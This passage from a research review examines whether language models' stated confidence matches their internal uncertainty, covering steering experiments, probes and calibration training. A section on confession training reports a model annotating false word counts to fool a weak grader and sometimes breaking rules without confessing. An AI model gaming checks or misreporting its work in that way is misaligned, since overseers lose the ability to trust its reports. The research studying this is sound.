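The choice of confidence measure can bias results in the models' favour. Liu and colleagues used resampling for their main results because other estimates of internal confidence agreed poorly with the models' wording in early trials. That is an odd reason, since the test is meant to find out whether confidence and wording agree. If the wording matched some other internal signal, or none, this choice would not reveal it.

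The studies also differ in how they resample and compare answers. Liu and colleagues generated the comparison answers by *beam search*, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing tokens at random, so the share of those answers that agree may not match how often a user would get the same reply. They also counted an answer that neither supported nor contradicted a claim as half a disagreement, whereas only contradictions counted in the 2024 test. A correct detail that the model usually leaves out would therefore get about 50% confidence in their study and full confidence in the 2024 test.

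A high agreement rate can also come from a short, mistaken line of reasoning that is easy to repeat. In one story that Gani and colleagues used, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B took three steps to answer the cockpit, which is wrong because Charles would expect the logbook in its usual place. Its resampling confidence was 1.0. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer, and its confidence was 0.54.

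### Matching wording to accuracy instead

Tests that compare a model's expressed confidence with its accuracy don't require choosing an internal measure. They show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong, but not whether the hedges reflect the model's internal uncertainty.

Tao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SimpleQA. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's wording had an AUROC of 0.62. An instruction to hedge when unsure raised this to 0.82 and cut the calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. The same instruction raised GPT-5's AUROC only from 0.50 to 0.53. Refusals count as zero confidence in the AUROC, so some of Claude's improvement may come from declining to answer more often.

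The two kinds of test can give opposite results. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges matched its accuracy better when it reasoned before answering. Gani and colleagues found that training on reasoning texts made two smaller models less faithful. The studies used different models and methods, but both results could hold for the same model if reasoning made it hedge more on difficult questions while its answers to them stayed the same from sample to sample.

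## Experiments inside the model: how stated confidence is produced

Comparing a model's wording with its repeated answers can show a mismatch, but not how the model arrives at the confidence it states. When a user asks "How confident are you?", the model might draw on an assessment it made while answering, or it might produce a number only after the request, based on the question and its answer. To find out which, researchers change the model's hidden states and see whether its stated confidence changes too. If an assessment already exists, a developer can look for ways to include it in the text.

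### How researchers intervene on a model

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. A researcher averages the hidden states from cases with high stated confidence, subtracts the average from cases with low stated confidence, and gets a vector $v$. At a chosen layer and token, the software then replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards low confidence. If the stated number rises and falls with $\alpha$, the direction influences it.

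Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers can copy the state at one token from a run with a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer. If the stated confidence falls although the text is unchanged, the copied state carried information about confidence.

Attention is the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into a token's hidden state. Researchers can block it between two positions to test whether information travels directly from one to the other.

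These experiments show what contributes to an output, but not the whole process behind it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on which prompts researchers choose and how they measure the effect.

### An assessment stored just after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested the two possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer and a line break, followed by a request for the model to rate its confidence. A hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so any information about confidence at the line break must come from processing the question and answer, not from the request.

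Steering at the line break moved the stated confidence up and down, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the last token before the answer. This order suggests that the model forms an assessment once it has an answer and later passes it on to the position where it produces the rating.

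The line break might instead hold the content of the answer. To check this, the researchers swapped the hidden state at the line break between questions. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence in a different answer, and a state from a high-confidence answer raised it. Both changes were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between answers with similar confidence.

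Attention blocking gave a weaker result. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the rating position to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model did not seem to compute its rating by attending to them again. But most ratings stayed the same whichever connection was blocked. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues consider the stored assessment the main source of stated confidence in these settings, but not the only one.

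Six measures based on token probabilities accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break accounted for 38%.

The wording of the request also affects the confidence rating. Ghosh and colleagues found that slightly different prompt templates produced scores that barely correlated with one another. The Qwen2.5 models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may give more consistent scores. Still, a score that changes with the template cannot come from a stored assessment alone.

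### Two partial readings of an internal state

Dharshan Kumaran also led two studies of abstention. The first, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), put 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected for calibration, and asked separately for a confidence rating in words. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them and was right on 69% of those it answered, compared with 64% of all the questions when it could not abstain.

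Option probabilities and ratings correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. The ratings did so even though they were worse than the probabilities at separating right from wrong answers.

Probes on Gemma's hidden states just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in the probabilities and 39% of the variation in the ratings. Much of what they predicted about one measure could not be inferred from the other. The researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. However, that state predicted correctness slightly less well than the option probabilities alone, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

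Gemma's abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers built the steering vector by contrasting cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases in which it preferred it only slightly. Adding such a vector should make the model abstain less, whether or not the vector represents confidence.

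### Confidence as commitment

The second study avoids this problem by measuring confidence before the prompt mentions abstention. In it, Kumaran found that confidence ratings predict whether a model will submit an answer better than they predict whether the answer is right. Across four models without a reasoning mode and two sets of questions, the ratings in words separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the calibrated option probabilities.

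A model could produce this pattern simply by withholding every answer it rates below 50%. Its ratings would then predict withholding perfectly, even if they predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted withholding (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

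Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. But noise in the model's internal estimate of correctness would produce much the same remainder if it affected both the rating and the decision. The difference hardly matters to a user, because under either interpretation part of the stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The hidden states show a similar split. Right after Gemma 4 31B answered, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer. A probe for correctness reached 0.66, about the same as a combination of the ratings and option probabilities. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the withholding probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. The signal about withholding therefore appeared mostly once the model had answered.

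Steering experiments suggest that this signal affects behaviour. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for option probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate this way.

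The gap between predicting withholding and predicting correctness also appeared in reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Some of the questions called for free-text answers. But in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them, stated confidence tracked correctness better than token probabilities did. A reasoning model has often reached its answer long before it writes the answer token, so that token's probability reveals little about earlier uncertainty.

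Commitment can also mean settling on an answer during the reasoning. In that sense, it is only weakly related to stated confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.15 across models and datasets, and 0.22 within a single response.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a good estimate of their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and trained a probe to predict the share that were right from the hidden state before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence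 the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

Each probe has a weight vector that points in some direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such vectors $u$ and $v$ align:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its predictive power.

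The angle between two directions depends on how they are computed, so a right angle does not prove that the two quantities are unrelated. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages, as in steering, the cosine rose to 0.26. Kumaran's results show a similar contrast. The weights of the correctness and withholding probes were almost exactly at right angles in Gemma 4, but the averaged directions for stated confidence and option probabilities had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48. A probe's weights can ignore information that overlaps with other parts of the hidden state, while a difference between averages includes everything that changes.

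When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine between the averaged directions dropped as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging confidence. Their set-up makes this explanation doubtful, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Being told to solve the problem seems to have been enough to reverse the relationship.

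Miao and Ungar then used steering to make the stated number match the probe's estimate:

1. The probe estimates the model's chance of answering the question correctly, say 40%.
2. A curve fitted on other questions shows which steering strength produces an average stated confidence of 40%.
3. The model states its confidence with that amount of steering, in a separate run that does not touch the answer. The final number is the average of 50 such statements.

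On maths problems, this cut the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The results do not include the probe's estimate on its own, which the developer already has after the first step. Printing that estimate directly would be simpler and avoid the 50 extra samples. The procedure is a roundabout way to improve an interface, but it shows that a developer can control the stated number without retraining the model.

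The direction carried over between subjects, but its effect differed greatly between models. A vector derived from maths moved Llama's average confidence on trivia questions from 6% at one extreme to 77% at the other. For Qwen the range was only 53% to 64%. To get a wide range of ratings for building the vectors, the researchers had prompted the model to be cautious or confident, so the vectors may partly represent obedience to such instructions.

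An accuracy probe may not track accuracy in every setting either. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on the correctness of first answers, then applied it unchanged as a simulated user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. Results on Llama-3-8B gave some support for this, but on four other models the pattern did not hold up on new questions.

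### A circuit that raises confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence too high. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a second prompt that replaced it with the correct one. They kept the cases where this replacement sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the change.

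The signal was concentrated in a small part of the network, mainly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections reproduced most of the effect. Removing the 3,000 most important connections eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers in both models on two of the three question sets. Eight of the ten most important components in Qwen were the same on all three question sets.

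Surprisingly, substituting a correct answer lowered confidence, and a control experiment suggests why. When asked about Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with "politician", which is correct, and separately with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Over many such questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered confidence by similar amounts. The circuit apparently produces higher confidence for the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

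This fits the idea of confidence as commitment, but the selection of cases limits what it shows. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence. Zhao and colleagues analysed those cases and found a different circuit, which shared none of its ten most important components with the first. The models therefore also have a mechanism that at least sometimes responds to a correct answer, and the first circuit explains one kind of overconfidence rather than all stated confidence.

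Steering the ten most important components away from overconfidence reduced the calibration error considerably. Zhao and colleagues compared steering with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past answers and uses it to convert each stated confidence into a better calibrated one. The table shows the calibration errors for the four combinations they tested.

| Model and questions | No correction | Best steering | Platt scaling |
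|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU exam questions | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |

Platt scaling did better than steering every time, even though the steering column uses the strength that worked best on the test questions. Zhao and colleagues say they aimed to confirm the circuit's role, not to beat existing methods. The comparison still matters to developers, because Platt scaling needs only the stated numbers and some answers marked right or wrong.

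Steering subtracts the same vector for every answer, and a model that is overconfident on every answer becomes better calibrated if all its stated confidence scores fall. The study reports no AUROC, so it does not show whether steering helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How much the hidden signal says about correctness

In all of these studies, hidden states contain information about confidence that the stated number leaves out. The studies differ on how much of that information is about whether the answer is correct. Miao and Ungar describe overconfidence as a failure to read out knowledge the model has. In Kumaran's Gemma 4 results, however, the hidden state after the answer added little information about correctness beyond what was already in the model's outputs.

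The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. A probe that predicts how many of 50 answers to a maths problem will be right can do well by detecting hard problems, whereas Kumaran's probe had to evaluate a single answer to a factual question. Miao and Ungar also did not test whether the words of the problem alone would predict accuracy equally well. In the probes of Ghosh and colleagues, the words alone accounted for much of the early signal.

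A model can also fail to use a good internal signal because it applies the wrong cut-off, which is a simpler explanation than a separate direction. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" to every question in a yes/no test. Its text therefore scored 0.50, which is chance, but predicting the answer from the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave 0.89, and a probe gave 0.96. The model had most of the information but applied the wrong cut-off. At 4 billion parameters, the direction the model used for its answers was as good as the probe's. These results concern answers rather than confidence ratings, but they are a reason not to assume that findings from the smallest models hold for larger ones.

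The experiments also bear on whether a confidence statement counts as *introspection*, a report by the model on its own internal state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires, among other things, that the report be accurate and that changing the state change the report. Stated confidence meets the second requirement, since steering the model or swapping its internal states changes the confidence it states. Whether it meets the first depends on what it is supposed to report. It is fairly accurate as a report of the model's readiness to commit, but a user who reads "90% sure" will take it as the chance that the answer is right.

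### Larger models and longer answers

Nearly all the interventions used open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters and short answers that software could mark. Kumaran and colleagues also found the stored assessment in the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, on maths and exam questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But in Magistral, disrupting only the hidden state after the answer had little effect, because information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning text.

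Other models may make less use of their reasoning when they rate their confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid increasing amounts of the reasoning from two models that process images and text. Stated confidence fell modestly until three-quarters of the reasoning was hidden, then rose when all of it was. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether the output looked plausible. A user would then get no warning about a faulty step that led to a plausible answer.

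Some evidence also comes from longer tasks. *DualStake* (2026) studied agents that search for documents before they answer, and replaced their hidden states with the average from correctly answered cases. This generally changed the stated confidence more than inserting the state from a random case did, particularly in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The effect was weaker and less regular in the version without instruction training.

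## Training experiments: teaching models to state the doubt they have

Training changes a model's weights, so the model can express doubt in an ordinary response, whereas steering changes its stated confidence only while somebody intervenes. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example responses. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Either way, the developer needs a label for how much doubt each response should express.

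### Hedges based on agreement

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which takes its labels from agreement among a model's answers and needs no answer key. It builds the training text in three steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, the software computes the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
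3. A table based on studies of human readers turns this share into a hedge. A second model works the hedge into the sentence, or the software simply adds a sentence such as "It is likely."

All ten hedged answers go into the training set, so that the model learns to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer. If six answers are Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, each Canberra answer agrees with five of the other nine and is hedged as "likely". The Sydney answers are hedged as "unlikely" and the Melbourne answer as "impossible".

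Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 to 0.53 for faithfulness on PopQA before training and 0.71 to 0.79 after training with hedges inside the sentence. The largest also reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. These scores alone prove little, since putting the same hedge on every answer can score 0.75. However, the hedges varied between answers to the same question. In one sample, the hedge on Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* was "very likely", and in another, the hedge on a different answer was "almost impossible".

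The lowest labels produce strange text. "Impossible" and "almost impossible" made up 54% of the largest model's hedges on PopQA. An answer the model gives once in ten tries has little support but isn't impossible. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, which reads like a denial rather than a guess.

To check whether the answers themselves had changed, Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training and grouped them by meaning. The two distributions were similar, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the type of hedge.

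### Rewarding a match with agreement

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) later applied FUT to Qwen3-8B in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, and accuracy over ten datasets dropped from 55% to 38%. So although FUT is meant to leave answers unchanged, it doesn't do so for every model.

Their own method, RLMF, trains a model to put a confidence number after each sentence. The reward is higher when the numbers match the agreement among the model's current samples. It also covers correctness, calibration and format, so training needs an answer key. In addition, the model predicts what share $\hat{F}$ of its numbers will be close to the agreement rate. If the true share is $F$, the accuracy of this prediction is

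$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2$$

For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$. This favours responses whose faithfulness the model predicted well.

The table compares methods on the ten datasets, with average accuracy in brackets. The researchers revised the faithfulness score to fix the problem with empty confidence ranges.

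| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 (31%) | 0.54 (55%) |
| Self-monitoring prompt | 0.67 (28%) | 0.63 (51%) |
| FUT | 0.66 (31%) | 0.67 (38%) |
| The same rewards without self-prediction | 0.77 (40%) | 0.51 (59%) |
| RLMF, confidence as numbers | 0.84 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| RLMF, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 (41%) | 0.83 (57%) |

RLMF used only 2,000 PopQA questions for training, but its scores were similar on all ten datasets, including maths. Even with a self-monitoring prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The trained model expresses its uncertainty only as numbers. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites these as hedges, so an interface that shows hedges has to run both models.

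### Writing a probe's score into the text

Agreement labels treat a repeated error as certain. A probe trained on correctness might avoid this, and Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used one to supply labels for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their method, Probe-SD, works as follows:

1. The researchers train a probe on right and wrong answers to 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. It reads the hidden state after the reasoning, just before the answer.
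2. The model answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores each response.
3. The software replaces every confidence number in the response with the probe's score, and another model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model, which has had no instruction training, on 10,000 edited responses.

In one response, Qwen wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The probe scored the answer at 0.665, so the software changed both mentions of 85% to 66% and left the rest of the response unchanged. After training, the model produces such numbers without the probe.

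Calibration error on new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.178 to 0.024 for Qwen. On three other sets (EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified), it fell from 0.542 to 0.113 for Qwen and from 0.634 to 0.140 for Ministral. The next table compares ways of setting Qwen's stated confidence on those three sets.

| Source of the stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
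| Original numbers, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on the share of samples that were correct | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on the share that gave the same answer | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Training on the probe's score for each response | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Training on the probe's average for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

ConfTuner separates right from wrong answers better than Probe-SD, but it trains only the final confidence number, and a user who reads the reasoning can see a contradictory one there. When a response also stated a confidence number within its reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases for ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

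The probe's labels worked better than the share of correct samples, although that share is a more accurate estimate of how often the model gets a question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe captures only what the hidden states contain, which the model can learn to express. The share of correct samples also varies for reasons that the hidden states don't reflect, and they think the model can only memorise that part. One result supports this explanation: combining the probe's ranking of the training examples with the values of the sample-based label gave about 70% of the improvement in calibration on the three new sets.

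The probe mostly detects which questions the model tends to get right. Its AUROC was only about 0.65 at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and labels averaged over each question worked best. The trained model's "66%" therefore reflects the question more than the particular answer. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its chance of answering the question correctly before it reasons, and the chance that its actual answer is correct after it reasons. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) also uses a probe on finished answers as a teacher, but it trains a separate predictor that runs before the model answers and leaves the model's wording unchanged.

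Probe-SD does little about consistent errors. Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, asking each test question with its options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every source they compared, and the probe's average was 0.67. The trained models got 84% of all MMLU questions right and were well calibrated, so their average confidence across all questions was probably close to 0.84. The probe's average on consistent errors is lower than that, so some signal may remain, as Tan and colleagues found with their probes. But a user who reads "67%" will still tend to accept the answer.

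### A failed prediction and a later repair

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested a simpler label on Gemma 3 4B. Its author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered the plan before collecting the data. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of correct answers to each question set its confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Unlike the self-consistency in the title, this label requires an answer key.

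Cacioli predicted that training on these labels would make stated confidence better at separating right from wrong answers to new questions. To avoid teaching the model false answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Almost every remaining label was 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of when to state lower confidence. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped after this result.

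Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from the model's token probabilities. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the labels shuffled among the questions, which gave an AUROC of 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on the right labels, not just on practice in writing percentages.

The repaired model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% in nearly all its answers. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so the stated confidence helped identify likely errors, though it was a poor estimate of the chance of being right. The model's accuracy was still only 49.7%. Accuracy had dropped just as much with the filter, so wrong answers in the training data cannot fully explain the drop.

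On MMLU, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy rose from 54% to 77%. The shuffled control doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the software could read only 66 of the control's 498 answers. The repair shows that a small model can learn to state a rough warning in a single response. But this is one unplanned result from one training run, and the model may have learned to recognise types of questions rather than read its own hidden states.

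### Marking risky steps during reasoning

A number at the end comes too late to change the reasoning. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write a marker for uncertainty as it reasons. The label comes from the final answer, which the software compares with an answer key:

| Final answer | No marker | Marker |
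|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is $5q - 2(1-q) = 7q - 2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it. The marker raises the expected reward when $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. A further penalty applies if the marker appears more than twice.

On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of responses with a proper final answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, which may explain much of that gain. Guo and colleagues also built a system that uses a probe near the marker to determine whether to search for documents. It flagged 88% of wrong answers in one test, compared with 15% before training.

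The reward does not depend on whether the marked step contains the error. Markers appeared throughout the responses, early enough to trigger a search, but they may not point to the faulty step. The probes of Subhnil and colleagues also failed to locate the faulty step reliably.

In a second experiment, the model stated a confidence $p$ after its answer and received a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2qp - p^2$, which is highest when the model states $p = q$. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, with accuracy almost unchanged.

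Both signals improved answers when they determined when the model searched for documents, a use that doesn't require showing the doubt to readers. Across five question sets, the model answered 25.9% of questions correctly without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. It answered 41.6% correctly when it searched only if its final confidence was low, and 40.9% when it searched in response to the marker.

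### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. Another model grades the report for honesty, without an answer key. This grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault does not lower that reward.

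Confessions are good at revealing broken instructions and shortcuts. One task required sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to fool a weak grader, then admitted in its confession that the counts were wrong. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, it broke the rules without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed the rules, so the share of violations left unconfessed would be higher.

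Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing is easy when there is evidence of what the model did. A false date leaves no such evidence. Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Yona and colleagues conclude that training cannot make a model report an error it does not represent internally.

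OpenAI is more optimistic and lists hallucinations among the behaviours the model is very likely to confess. Both views could be right if the model can admit to guessing even when it doesn't know whether the guess was wrong. Such an admission would naturally go in the list of uncertainties, but neither OpenAI post reports how well that list separates true claims from false ones.

### Labels that go out of date

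The correct label for a training example depends on the model's knowledge at the time of training. If a developer collects "I don't know" responses and the model later learns those facts, training on the old responses teaches it to express doubt it no longer has. The model needs examples to learn how to hedge, but a fixed set reflects its earlier knowledge, a problem Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox.

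Fine-tuning can make the labels outdated. Qwen3-8B lost 17 points of accuracy under FUT, so many of its agreement rates probably changed too. With Probe-SD, the labels come from the hidden states of one version of the model, while training starts from another. RLMF, which uses reinforcement learning, reduces the problem by recomputing agreement from the current model's samples.

### Preference training and confident tone

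Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the more confident answer, the reward model can learn to favour a confident tone even when the content is wrong. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favour confident responses, and Miao and Ungar note that this training pushes stated confidence further towards certainty.

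High stated confidence also makes later training harder. Reinforcement learning works only on responses the model produces, and a model that nearly always gives "95%" rarely produces "30%", even when that would earn a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses supervised fine-tuning first, to change the range of numbers the model states. Preference training afterwards could undo the improvement unless it also rewards accurate hedges. Confessions avoid this conflict by rewarding the report separately.

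### Learned style or a link to the model's own state?

A model could score well in many of these tests by learning to express doubt on certain questions. Cacioli's shuffled labels rule out only the simplest explanation, that the model learned a format. RLMF's success on maths after training on trivia makes it less likely that the model learned a narrow rule about rare names. After FUT, a model hedges differently on different answers to the same question, which shows that its hedging depends on more than the question, though it might still depend on how familiar the answer looks.

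The evidence from inside trained models is mixed. Guo and colleagues compared hidden states before and after training. Confidence training left their overall structure almost unchanged, while marker training altered the later layers. The researchers think confidence training sharpened an existing signal, but similar hidden states don't prove that the new wording depends on that signal. They also ran experiments that changed a single token's hidden state, which they describe as only suggestive.

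Comparing models could provide stronger evidence. If a model predicts its own agreement rates better than a second model trained on the same examples does, it probably uses information that isn't in the text. Barak and colleagues propose a related test of whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own transcripts than about another model's. They had not run it as of January 2026.

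## Experiments and surveys with readers: confidence in words and numbers

Training can bring a model's stated doubt closer to its internal uncertainty or to its chance of being right. Studies of whether this helps readers often mix four outcomes. *Trust* is what people report about a system, such as how reliable they think it is or whether they want to use it. *Agreement* is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. *Discrimination* is how well a person separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If people rate the chance that each answer is right, researchers can compute an AUROC from the ratings, as they do for a model's own scores. *Decision accuracy* is the share of people's final answers that are right.

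One outcome can change without the others. Suppose a reader accepts everything an AI writes until a hedge is added to every answer, and then rejects half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Agreement falls from 100% to 50%, but the reader discriminates between right and wrong answers no better than before. Decision accuracy may rise or fall, depending on what the reader uses instead of the rejected answers.

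### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they took from token probabilities for the exam questions and from P(True) for trivia.

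| Measure | GPT-3.5, exams | PaLM 2, exams | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers with matched hedges | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
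| Calibration error, readers with matched hedges | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

With the models' default explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance. Their calibration error on the exam questions came mainly from trusting the models too readily. Some of this may be due to how the researchers chose the questions, since they picked from all levels of model confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 in the original sample. A reader who correctly expected it to get about 85% of trivia questions right would look overconfident on the selected ones.

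A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with short ones. The long explanations had a median length of 115 words for GPT-3.5, while the short ones used about nine words to give only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the answers.

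### Matching hedges to the model's confidence

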